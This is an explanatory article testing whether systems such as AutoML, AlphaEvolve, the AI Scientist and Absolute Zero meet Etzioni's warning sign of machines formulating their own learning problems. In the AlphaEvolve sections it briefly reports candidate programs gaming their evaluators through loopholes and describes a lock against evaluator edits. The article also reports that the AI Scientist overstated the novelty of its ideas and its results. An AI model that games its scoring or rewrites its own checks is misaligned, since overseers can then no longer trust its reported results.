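# Do automated AI-research systems meet Etzioni's first warning sign, machines that formulate their own learning problems?

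## What Etzioni's first canary says, and how to test a system against it

In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed four warning signs that human-level AI was near. Human-level AI means a system with the range and versatility of human abilities, not one that excels at a single task. He called the signs canaries, after the caged birds that coal miners once took underground because gas would overcome the birds first. Each canary is a new AI capability, and it falls when AI gains that capability.

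The first of Etzioni's four canaries was a machine that formulates its own learning problems. Programs now do a growing share of AI research, and setting up learning problems is a large part of that work, so this canary may already have fallen. Whether it has depends on what Etzioni meant, and his wording is open to more interpretations than the short phrase suggests.

### The argument of the 2020 article

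Etzioni was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and a professor at the University of Washington. His article, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", came out in MIT Technology Review in the week of 25 February, when Aryeh Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, summarised it for an online forum. A critical reply on another forum, LessWrong, reproduces the whole text between its objections: *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence …”*

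Etzioni was answering writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that an AI far more capable than people could threaten humanity's survival. Etzioni thought people could speculate about that endlessly, and he wanted to ask an empirical question instead, which was what they would see before such an AI arrived. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, came too late to serve as a warning because a machine that passed it would already have human-level AI. His four earlier milestones, or canaries, were the automatic formulation of learning problems, cars that drive themselves as well as people drive, AI doctors, and programs that pass limited versions of the Turing test. He saw no cause for alarm as long as none of these had been reached.

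Etzioni began his case for the first canary with AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He did not count the win as a canary because he credited it to DeepMind's researchers, who had framed the problem and designed the algorithm that the program ran. He thought this reliance on people also explained why it took years of hard work to carry a success from one narrow challenge to the next. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned to play world-class Go in a few hours, but by his account it had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017.

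He then extended the point to machine learning in general, the method in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples. People pick the question, prepare the examples and choose the technique, and the machine does the remaining statistical calculation. Machines do that better than any human, but Etzioni called it only "the last mile of learning". He compared the machines to penguin chicks, which eat fish that an adult has caught, digested and put into their beaks. Nobody would conclude that the chicks know how to fish. In an earlier talk, which MIT Technology Review reported, he had put the human share of machine learning at 99 percent, a number better taken as emphasis than as a measurement.

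Etzioni contrasted the chick with a teenager learning to drive. She wants to be independent of her parents, so she plans driving lessons and weekend practice. She picks a specific skill to improve, such as parallel parking, then gathers data and labels it ("The angle was wrong this time"). She also learns from what other people tell her, such as an instructor's explanation of how to use the side mirrors. "Humans identify, frame, and shape learning problems," Etzioni concluded, and machines could not do any of this even remotely. A program that did would be the first canary, and in 2020 he did not think one was anywhere close.

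One step in this argument is too strong if taken strictly. Every program runs an algorithm that people or their programs created. If that were enough to give people all the credit, no machine could ever trigger the canary, and it would be useless as a warning. The learner driver suggests a more workable test. She did not design her own brain either, but she made a series of decisions about one particular learning problem. For any program, we can ask who made such decisions about its learning problem.

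### The more exact version

Etzioni returned to the canary that October in an interview with John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, published as Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He called it probably the most interesting of the four, and Etchemendy thought it the best. Etzioni used the penguin example again and called AlphaGo's win "a human victory", but this time he was more specific about the division of labour. People define the problem and the representation (the form in which the program receives its data) and do everything else except the last step, in which the program finds statistical patterns. The canary would be a program that chooses what to learn, labels the data and formulates the loss function. He ended the list with "et cetera", so he did not mean it to be complete.

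A learning problem is a task set up so that a machine can learn it, with a target, data and a measure of success. This is close to the field's usage. Tom Mitchell, who supervised Etzioni's doctorate, wrote that a learning problem is well defined once someone has fully specified the task, the measure of performance and the experience the program learns from. Lecture slides for *Ling/CSE 472*, a computational linguistics course at the University of Washington, quote his sentence and add questions, including why anyone cares about the task and how people collect the data.

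A loss function is the formula that scores a learning program's errors. IBM's *What is a loss function?* explains that the loss is small when the model's predictions are accurate and large when they are not, and that training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss. Whoever writes the loss function therefore decides what the program will treat as a mistake and how much each mistake counts.

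### Five parts of a learning problem

Put together, the two texts yield a checklist of five parts. The checklist is this reference's and not Etzioni's; he never drew one up.

| Part | The learner driver in the 2020 article | The program in the Stanford HAI interview |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | Wants to drive, to be independent of her parents | Perhaps included in what it "wants" to learn |
| The specific target | Get better at parallel parking | Settles on something to learn |
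| The data and labels | "The angle was wrong this time" | Labels the data |
| The measure of success | Only implied: a wrong angle presupposes a right one | Formulates the loss function |
| Revision in the light of feedback | Takes in the instructor's advice on mirrors | Not mentioned |

Two items in Etzioni's texts don't have their own rows in the table. The driver's plan of lessons and weekend practice belongs with the data because it determines where her experience will come from. The representation also belongs with the data.

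The parts are listed separately because a machine can supply some of them while people supply the rest. AlphaZero produced its own data and labels by playing against itself and using the result of each game as the label for the positions in it. DeepMind supplied the aim and the target, and the rules of Go determined what counted as winning. During the basic training of language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, nobody labels anything by hand, because the next word in each passage is the label. (The LessWrong reply makes a similar point about GPT-2, an early language model.) But researchers chose next-word prediction as the task, and they assembled the text.

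### A narrow and a broad reading

The two texts leave open whether the program must also come up with the aim. On the narrow reading, a program meets the warning sign if it sets up its own target, data, labels and measure of success, even if someone else gave it the general aim. On the broad reading, the program must also originate the aim, as a person does when deciding to learn to drive. Revision is on the checklist because Etzioni counted the use of feedback among the driver's abilities, but neither reading requires it.

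Etzioni's name for the canary, "the automatic formulation of learning problems", supports the narrow reading. So does most of the list he gave Etchemendy, since labelling data and writing a loss function are technical steps that have nothing to do with motives. Mitchell's definition also supports it, because T, P and E don't include the reason for caring about a task. People, too, often work towards aims that others give them. If a supervisor tells a doctoral student to "do something useful about parking", and the student comes back with a target, a set of photographs and a way of scoring the results, the student has formulated a learning problem.

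Etzioni's example of a learner driver supports the broad reading. He wrote that human learning starts from "a personal motivation", and he included that motivation among "these human abilities" that he said machines lack. His verb "identify" also suggests finding a problem that nobody has pointed out. In the earlier talk, he distinguished intelligence from autonomy and said that AI systems could be highly intelligent at a specific task while having little autonomy. In a 2026 interview, reported in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he described AI agents as "still tools working on our behalf". A tool that works on someone's behalf gets its aim from that person, so the remark fits the broad reading, but it is weak evidence because he was rejecting the idea that AI is a new digital species and the canary did not come up.

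Both readings are hard to apply in borderline cases. The narrow one needs a line between a general aim and a specific target, but instructions come in every degree of detail, from "Help our pupils park better", which leaves nearly everything open, to "predict the distance from the kerb in these 10,000 photographs", which leaves very little. A program given the second instruction has not set its own target, however cleverly it proceeds. The broad reading needs an account of what counts as originating an aim. A program that draws a topic at random from a long list has an aim that no person picked for it, but unlike Etzioni's driver, it has no reason for that aim. Etzioni's texts do not settle which reading is right, so each system needs a verdict under both.

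### A worked example: bad parallel parking

Suppose someone wants a program that judges from a photograph whether a car is badly parked. Google's developer guide *Framing an ML problem* covers most of the decisions that come before training.

The first step is to choose an aim, because "spot bad parking" could serve several. A city might want to fine drivers who block the road, or a driving school might want its pupils to park better. In this example, the aim is the driving school's.

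Google's guide separates the ideal outcome from the model's goal. Here the ideal outcome is that pupils park better, while the model's goal must be something a program can output. That could be an estimate of the distance between the wheels and the kerb, or a label of "good" or "bad". If the school prefers the labels, it has to define them. It might count a car as badly parked when it stands more than 30 centimetres from the kerb.

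Somebody also has to choose the data, including where the camera stands, how many photographs to take, and whether to include rain, darkness and hills. Somebody then has to label which cars are badly parked. An instructor with a tape measure could do this, but slowly. A faster option is a proxy label, which stands in for something that is hard to measure directly. Here, the proxy could be whether the driver got back in and tried again. Google warns that every proxy has faults, and this one would mislabel a decent attempt that a careful driver corrected or a terrible one that a careless driver left alone.

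The measure of success includes the loss function, and a poorly chosen one can score a right and a wrong decision the same. Suppose a car stands 29 centimetres from the kerb, just inside the limit. One version of the program estimates 27 centimetres and passes the car, while another estimates 31 and fails it. Squared error, a common loss function, gives both versions the same score, since $(27-29)^2 = (31-29)^2 = 4$, although only the first judged the car correctly. Google's guide describes a similar case, in which a model predicts how often people will view a video and the software stores popular videos differently.

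If the program instead outputs a probability for each of the two words, the usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct word. For a badly parked car, a program that put 90 percent on "bad" gets a loss of about 0.11, and one that put 10 percent on it gets about 2.30. The school might multiply the loss on badly parked cars by five if it thinks missing one is five times as serious as a false alarm. The school also needs a measure outside the program, such as the share of pupils who park properly in their driving test, because the program can score well on its photographs without making the pupils better at parking.

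Revision happens later, but the school has to plan for it now. It should set aside photographs the program will not train on, and decide who will look at the errors and what they may change. If the program fails every car on a slope, the remedy may be more photographs of hills or a new definition of "bad".

Only now does training start. The program has to find the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

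$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The school has fixed the photographs $x_i$, their labels $y_i$, the number of photographs $n$ and the loss function $\ell$. The symbol $f$ stands for the type of model. Choosing the model is part of what Etzioni called designing the solution, and is not one of the five parts, because changing the model does not change the learning problem. The machine's share is the last mile, which is the search for $\theta$.

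## AutoML and AlphaEvolve: the machine searches, people set the problem

In the parking example, the machine searched only for the parameters. In automated machine learning (AutoML), it also chooses the model. The user supplies a table of examples, says which column holds the labels, and picks a metric such as accuracy. The software then trains many candidates, tests each on held-back examples, and returns the one with the best score. Candidates can differ in the type of model, in settings such as the size of each correction during training, and in how they turn raw records into inputs. People, usually the engineers who built the tool, also set the range of candidates the software may try, which is called the search space.

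AutoML automates much skilled work, but it is the work Etzioni called designing the solution, and somebody has to set the problem first. *Prediction Factory* (2018), a paper about automating more of the process, notes that users of these tools must start with a well-defined prediction task and prepared data. They often still have to decide how far ahead to predict.

### AutoML-Zero: almost nothing built in

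Most AutoML tools assemble their candidates from parts that experts designed, so they might depend on people only because their search spaces are so narrow. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed nearly all of those parts. Each candidate was a small program with three functions. Setup set the starting values, Predict produced an answer, and Learn adjusted the program's memory after seeing the correct answer. All three began empty, and the search could fill them using 65 mathematical operations of the kind people typically learn by the end of high school. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

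The search imitated evolution. In each cycle the software drew a few programs at random, copied the best one, made a random change to the copy and discarded the oldest program in the population. A change might insert an instruction, alter one, or scramble a whole function. Even for a trivial task, perhaps one program in $10^{12}$ could learn it, so the team built the system to test up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core. The search still found two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how much each parameter contributed to an error. When training data were scarce, it also found something like dropout, a technique that adds noise to stop a network from memorising its examples.

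People completely specified what AutoML-Zero's programs had to learn, although the system started with almost no knowledge of how to learn. For the main experiments, Real and colleagues made two-way classification tasks from CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny labelled photographs. Their evaluator, the code that runs and scores each candidate program, trained the program on some photographs, tested it on others and took the median accuracy across tasks.

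### Which customers will leave?

It is easy to underestimate how much work that specification takes. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) divides a prediction task into an outcome, a time window for measuring it, and a lead, which is how far ahead the prediction must be made. Suppose an online shop that sells no subscriptions wants to predict which customers will leave. Customers never cancel, so the shop has to define "leaving" by something that appears in its purchase records.

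Suppose the shop counts customers as having left if they buy nothing for 30 days, and it wants two weeks' notice to send them an offer. A prediction made on 1 June then covers 15 June to 14 July. A weekly customer who spends those weeks abroad and comes back on 20 July is labelled "left". With a 90-day window, which runs to 12 September, the same customer is labelled "stayed". Someone who buys presents every May and November is labelled "left" under both definitions, even though they will return in November. AutoML cannot detect that any of these labels is wrong, because it evaluates its models only against the labels.

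The lead time matters too, because without one the model could score well by spotting people who have already stopped visiting, when an offer would come too late. A bad choice of metric can be just as hard to notice. If 5 percent of customers leave, a model that predicts that nobody will leave is right 95 percent of the time but useless to the shop. A tool told to maximise accuracy may return a model close to that one. Like the driving school, the shop has to weigh one kind of mistake against the other.

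### The last step on the ladder

Karmaker and colleagues ranked AutoML tools on seven levels, from 0, where people program everything by hand, to 6, where the software does everything from formulating the task to recommending results. Level 5 adds prediction engineering, their term for constructing labelled examples for a chosen task, but only level 6 includes formulating the task itself. In 2020 they had no system to list at level 6 and printed question marks instead. Their hypothetical example was a hospital where doctors enter their goals and the software works out which prediction problems would serve those goals. This very nearly matches Etzioni's first warning sign, read narrowly, and these specialists had independently made it their highest level.

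They also explained why it was hard. A program can mechanically produce targets from a table of US flights by combining an entity, a filter and an operation, such as "for each airline, the longest delay of any flight". The number of possible targets grows exponentially with the number of columns and operations. Somebody has to pick the ones worth predicting, and the paper leaves open how a program could judge the quality of a task. So merely listing possible targets should not count for much towards the canary.

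Other surveys also found little work on automating problem formulation. In *Problem Learning* (2021), Zhang called problem definition "the last missing piece of the puzzle" in automating machine learning and found it mostly unexplored. *A General Recipe for Automated Machine Learning in Practice* (2023) reviewed AutoML papers and found only two that included task formulation. Most of the papers were about choosing models and tuning their settings.

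Agents built on language models have since taken over part of this work. *CVEvolve* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Argonne National Laboratory that helps scientists process images, for example to find peaks in X-ray diffraction data. The scientist describes the task, the data and the metric in ordinary language. The agent inspects the files, writes the evaluator and searches for a good algorithm. This is closer to prediction engineering than to task formulation, because the scientist still says what to look for and what counts as finding it. DeepMind has built an assistant that does similar work for AlphaEvolve. Two systems are too few to generalize about agents, but they show that an agent can now turn a description into a working evaluator without a human programmer.

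### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what the user has to bring: an evaluator, and a starting program with marks around the code that the system may change. The starting program has to run, but it can be crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It samples a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration.
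2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent's code. The 2025 version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for volume and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, where later rounds can draw on them.

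The evaluator is a function $h$ that maps a solution to one or more numbers, which AlphaEvolve tries to make as large as possible:

$$h(\text{solution}) = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

The user must provide the evaluation function $h$. If the user wants the largest possible graph with some property, for example, $h$ runs the candidate program to produce a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. A language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, but the user still chooses which quality to grade. In the white paper's overview diagram, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?"

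### What it achieved

AlphaEvolve's results on the "How?" have been impressive. Novikov and colleagues tried it on over 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. For example, it raised the record in 11 dimensions for the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping, from 592 to 593. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems it improved on and advised on how to formulate them for the system. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, complained that DeepMind had not published how much human time or how many attempts the results took.

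The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4×4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers. Davis doubted its practical value because a complex multiplication takes three ordinary ones, so the method might need anywhere from 50 to 144 on real matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, answered that objection by converting AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one that uses only rational numbers. They also point to an earlier announcement of a similar result, which weakens the claim that AlphaEvolve was first.

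AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Engineers asked it to divide up large matrix multiplications so that they run faster on Google's chips, and scored the results by measured running time. The resulting code ran 23 percent faster on average than the experts' version and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The automated search took days, compared with months for engineers. A system that improves its own underlying model clearly matters for the pace of AI, although Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said each cycle of improvement takes months. It is weak evidence for Etzioni's first warning sign, because engineers chose the bottleneck and the score.

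### Stating the problem

Accounts differ on how hard it is to supply the "What?". Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and usually needed no more than a few hours to set one up. But they took their problems from the mathematical literature, where they were already stated precisely, and most involved finding a bound on some number. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it. In one case, it fell well short of the best known construction until the researchers told it what size was possible, and then it reached that size.

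Open research questions took much longer to set up. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. DeepMind's in-house experts had already spent many months learning which problem statements led the system to valid solutions. A request for a better kissing number in 24 dimensions looks complete to a mathematician, but AlphaEvolve did better on such problems with a time-limited search that improved the arrangement of spheres and the search program together.

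One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. The score gave no credit for near misses, so the search had no measure of progress. The mathematician suggested partial scores, but warned that slicing 99 percent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing them all. DeepMind's team proposed a heavy penalty for each missed edge. AlphaEvolve took no part in this discussion of what the problem should be.

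Loopholes led to more revision, as when one candidate program raised its score by defining a new kind of list and changing what "length" meant. The mathematician Gergely Bérczi, whose work the study cites among its outcomes, also ran into loopholes in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), where he was looking for a formula to show that a certain geometric procedure must eventually stop. Early candidates exploited a quantity that happened to reveal how long the procedure had been running. Over about eleven runs, he revised the test cases, inputs and scoring by hand, and he found that matching these to his mathematical goal took more time than anything else.

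By the time of the 2026 study, mathematicians no longer had to write the code. An assistant drafted the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator from a plain description. The drafts were often wrong or incomplete at first, partly because the descriptions were, so users tested them on a small scale and asked for changes. A second agent looked for known loopholes. One participant deliberately gave the assistant few details because it was easier to see and correct its guesses. The assistant also worked from advice that DeepMind's team had written into its prompt, so some of its skill in framing problems came from those earlier months of human work.

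AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluator once a run starts. This is a sensible precaution, since the easiest way to raise a score is to rewrite the code that computes it. It also means that the search could never meet Etzioni's first warning sign, however capable its language model is. The assistant is better evidence of what such models can do, because it can write a usable measure of success when a person supplies the target and checks the result.

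### The loss function that AlphaEvolve rewrote

There is still a good case that AlphaEvolve met Etzioni's first warning sign. Etzioni told Etchemendy that the sign would be a program that formulates the loss function, among other things, and AlphaEvolve rewrote a loss function in its work on matrix multiplication.

A method with $R$ multiplications corresponds to a way of writing a fixed three-dimensional array of numbers, $T$, as a sum of $R$ simple pieces. The starting program adjusted the pieces to reduce the squared error:

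$$L_{\text{old}} = \Big\| T - \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r \Big\|^2$$

AlphaEvolve's version, leaving out some added noise, was

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} + \lambda_t D + \mu P$$

Here $D$ measures how far the entries are from whole and half numbers, $P$ penalises large entries, and $\lambda_t$ and $\mu$ are weights; $\lambda_t$ changes during training. AlphaEvolve also changed the starting values and the procedure for updating the pieces. The rewrite took 15 successive changes, and Novikov and colleagues rightly call it highly non-trivial.

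But $L_{\text{new}}$ served a goal that people had set. The evaluator scored each program only by the smallest $R$ it reached and how often it reached that $R$ from different random starts. A loss function that led to worse scores would have lost out. The idea behind $D$ also came from people. In the prompt, the researchers had asked for near-whole numbers, and the evaluator rounded entries to whole or half numbers to make sure that the method was exact.

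In the parking example's terms, AlphaEvolve supplied the loss that guides training, and people still set the driving test. Zhang makes the same distinction, listing the automatic design of loss functions as an existing field of research, separate from the unsolved task of choosing problems. If inventing a training rule were enough to meet Etzioni's first warning sign, AutoML-Zero would have met it within weeks of his article, because its search had to find a rule for using errors in training.

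The follow-up work on the 48-multiplication result is a better example of setting a problem. Dumas and colleagues asked whether an equivalent method could avoid complex numbers, and then how few additions it would need. AlphaEvolve's evaluator rewarded neither improvement, so it did not steer the search toward them.

### Verdicts on the five parts

| Part | AutoML | AutoML-Zero | AlphaEvolve's search | AlphaEvolve with the assistant |
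|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | People | People | People | People |
| The specific target | People | People | People | People; the assistant puts it into a workable form |
| The data and labels | People | People | People, where the problem uses data | Shared; the assistant can write test code, and people check it |
| The measure of success | People | People, apart from the rule each program learns by | People, apart from the training loss | The assistant drafts it; people correct and approve it |
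| Revision in the light of feedback | Machine revises the model; people revise the problem | Machine revises the learning method; people revise the problem | Machine revises the solution; people revise the problem | People decide what to change; the assistant redrafts |

None of the four meets Etzioni's first warning sign on the broad reading, because people supplied every aim. The assistant comes closest on the narrow reading, but it falls short, mainly because it did not choose the target. The mathematicians came with a specific problem to solve.

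## The AI Scientist and programs that write their own training tasks

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist with university researchers in Britain and Canada. Unlike AlphaEvolve, the system starts from a research area and looks for a problem within it. It is a chain of programs that use language models to think of an idea, test it by experiment and write a paper about the result. Its developers set it to work on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer, so the problems it comes up with are mostly learning problems.

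### The 2024 version and its starter code

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave a system a broad research direction and a small working program, such as one that trains a language model on Shakespeare. The system proposed ideas, planned experiments for each, and scored its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searched a database of scientific papers and dropped any idea too close to published work. A coding assistant then altered the starter program, ran the experiments and planned each new one based on the results of the last. Finally, the system wrote a paper. The whole process cost less than $15 per paper.

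The starter program determined much of the learning problem. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, expected a written request to be enough, but they had to state a goal (recommender systems that use less energy), supply two example ideas, and spend about 15 hours building a program that trained a film recommender on public ratings and measured its errors. People therefore chose the data and the main measure of success. The system chose specific targets and revised its experiments, which is too little to meet the narrow reading of Etzioni's warning sign. Its automated reviews later listed as a weakness the papers' reliance on one small dataset, which Beel and colleagues had put in the starter program.

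The work was also poor. The system labelled all ten of its ideas as novel, although several were well known, and five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. One experiment that ran was supposed to compare four values of a setting, but the system left it at 2 throughout. Another paper presented a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as an energy saving, although memory use had gone up. Still, each paper cost only about $6 and took about three and a half hours of human work, and Beel and colleagues thought a careless instructor might pass one as undergraduate coursework.

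### From a theme to a dataset

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the starter program. People supply a theme, and the system writes its own code and tries many versions of an experiment in parallel. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising version to continue from.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature*) describes one such run. This version of the system normally works out its own topic from a theme. The topic of this run was shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy feature that merely happens to accompany the right answer. The system's hypothesis was that slowing down learning on certain parameters would make a network less prone to this.

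To test the hypothesis, the system created data with a known shortcut by adding colour to MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. If most of the 3s in the training images are red, for example, a network can do well by learning that red means 3, but it will fail when the colours change. The system then fixed a crash, made the shortcut stronger, and rebalanced the images so that no combination of colour and digit was missing from the training or test set. It also used photographs of celebrities and of birds. Finally, it varied parts of its method to see which mattered.

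| Part | In the shortcut-learning run | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | Contribute something new to machine learning | People |
| The specific target | Find out whether slower learning on some parameters reduces reliance on shortcuts | The system |
| The data and labels | Digits in misleading colours, then faces and birds | The system added the colours to digits that people had labelled; people apparently supplied the other two datasets |
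| The measure of success | How well the network resists the shortcut | The system, in code it wrote |
| Revision in the light of feedback | A stronger shortcut, rebalanced groups, more datasets | The system |

The last row shows the clearest difference from AlphaEvolve. Rebalancing the colours changes what the test measures, so the system was revising the problem itself. In AlphaEvolve, people did that, and the search revised only the solutions.

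### One paper in three

The developers also entered the system's papers for peer review at a 2025 workshop on deep-learning ideas that had unexpectedly failed. Yamada and colleagues report that they gave the system the workshop's theme and got about twenty ideas. They then changed the instructions to ask for real-world applications and got about twenty more. They picked three ideas, ran each several times, and submitted the best paper for each idea. They did not edit any of the papers.

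The workshop reviewed 43 submissions. The reviewers knew that some came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, so the chance that at least one of three average papers would be accepted was about 97 percent ($1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$, if the decisions were independent). The acceptance is therefore weak evidence of quality, especially since the papers had been heavily selected. The developers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

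The accepted paper is better evidence about whether the system formulates its own learning problems. The AI Scientist proposed adding a penalty to a network's loss function to discourage abrupt changes in how the network represents successive symbols. The penalty was meant to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system tested the idea on artificial arithmetic expressions and reported that it did not work. It wrote this loss function to test its own hypothesis, unlike AlphaEvolve, which rewrote one to serve a target that people had set.

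Yamada and colleagues later found that about 57 percent of the test data overlapped with the training data. In the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues list "naive or underdeveloped ideas" among the system's common failures, though Sakana AI says in its announcement of the paper that they occur only "occasionally".

All these results reflect the models in use at the time. Beel and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and the workshop papers date from early 2025. Lu and colleagues tested the system with a range of models and found that papers from newer models got higher scores from an automated reviewer. That reviewer agreed with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with one another.

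### The doctoral-student argument

People arguably still did the important part. They chose machine learning as the field, then chose the theme, and they decided which ideas were worth pursuing. In the version with starter code, they also prompted the model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wanted to publish a significant paper.

But doctoral students get similar direction, and nobody concludes from it that their professors formulated their problems. A supervisor suggests the field, journals set the standards, and somebody else decides which projects to fund. Yamada and colleagues compare their own selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit.

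The obvious reply is that a student can leave the field and has her own reasons for being in it. Her reasons matter more than her freedom to leave. A student whose visa ties her to one laboratory may be unable to leave, but she still has some reason for wanting an answer, even if it is only to get the degree. The AI Scientist looks for new results because it is prompted to. This reply succeeds on the broad reading, so the AI Scientist does not meet the warning sign in that sense, but it is irrelevant on the narrow reading, which allows someone else to supply the general aim. The objections about the field and the prompt need the broad reading for the same reason.

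Human selection is a more serious objection because it also bears on the narrow reading. Karmaker and colleagues thought the hard part of formulating tasks was telling which ones were worthwhile, and here people picked three of about forty ideas. Lu and colleagues answer in the *Nature* paper that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a good answer to the question of who formulated each problem, since choosing among complete proposals adds no target or dataset to them. But it does not show that the system could have found the three best ideas by itself. Beel and colleagues saw no sign that the 2024 version even used its own scores for interest and feasibility.

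Poor quality counts against formulation only in some cases. The AI Scientist's tendency to rediscover known ideas should not disqualify it, because Etzioni's own example is a learner driver who wants to get better at parallel parking, which is hardly an original target. The overlap between training and test data in the accepted paper is a fault in the problem itself. The paper was supposed to test whether a network could handle new combinations, and a network can answer a repeated question from memory. But human researchers make the same mistake, and people still say they formulated a problem, though badly.

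The version that starts from a theme therefore meets Etzioni's first warning sign on the narrow reading, though not reliably. The 2024 version does not meet it on that reading, and neither version meets it on the broad reading.

### Programs that set their own exercises

The AI Scientist still differs from Etzioni's example, in which the driver who sets herself a problem is also the one who learns. It sets problems for small networks, and the language models that generate those problems do not change. Taken literally, Etzioni's warning sign is a machine that writes its own tasks and then trains on them.

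Programs that write their own training tasks are older than Etzioni's article. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), which appeared thirteen months earlier, in January 2019, describes an algorithm that invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training the walkers to cross them. The algorithm begins with flat ground and adds gaps, stumps and rough terrain. It keeps new courses that look hard but learnable, and occasionally tries walkers from one course on another. Some of the courses it invented and solved were too hard for walkers trained on them from scratch. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), appeared the month after Etzioni's article.

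Etzioni's statement that machines could not even remotely formulate learning problems was therefore too strong, at least on the narrow reading. But POET's problems were all walking tasks, and people had chosen walking and decided what counted as doing it well. Wang and colleagues thought a truly open-ended system would eventually have to change its reward function too.

### How Absolute Zero works

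*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. One model plays two roles, a proposer that writes coding tasks and a solver that attempts them. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees some of these and has to work out the rest.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that adds up the even numbers in a list, with the input [3, 4, 8]. Python runs it and gets 12. In one type of task, the solver gets the program and the list and must predict the 12. In another, it gets the program and the 12 and must find a list that produces 12. Either [3, 4, 8] or [12] would be correct. In the third type, it gets several inputs and outputs with a short description and must write the program. Python checks every answer, so nobody has to label anything.

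The proposer earns a reward that depends on the solver's success rate $s$ over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Four successes give a reward of 0.5, and seven give 0.125. The reward is zero if the solver always or never succeeds, because the task provides nothing to learn from yet. The reward is highest for tasks the solver can barely do, although Zhao and colleagues write that the formula favours moderate difficulty.

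Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input. A 7-billion-parameter model, already trained on human-written text and code, improved its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model had practised only on code.

It is less clear how much the model gained from learning to choose its tasks. In a test on a sister model, Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and only prompted it for tasks, and the average score fell by only 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. Restricting the system to one of the three task types lowered the average by 3.5 points. On these figures, the variety of task types, which people had chosen, mattered more than what the proposer learned from its reward. However, even an untrained proposer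 writes its own tasks, so the result is evidence about how well the machine formulates problems, not about whether it does.

### What people still fix

People fixed the three types of task, the use of Python as the checker, and the reward formula. They also wrote the filter that rejects programs which crash, use forbidden software packages, or give different outputs on different runs. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that, in experiments on this kind of training, removing the filter caused an irreversible collapse whatever the reward. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats collapse as the default outcome when either the filter or the reward's link to reality fails.

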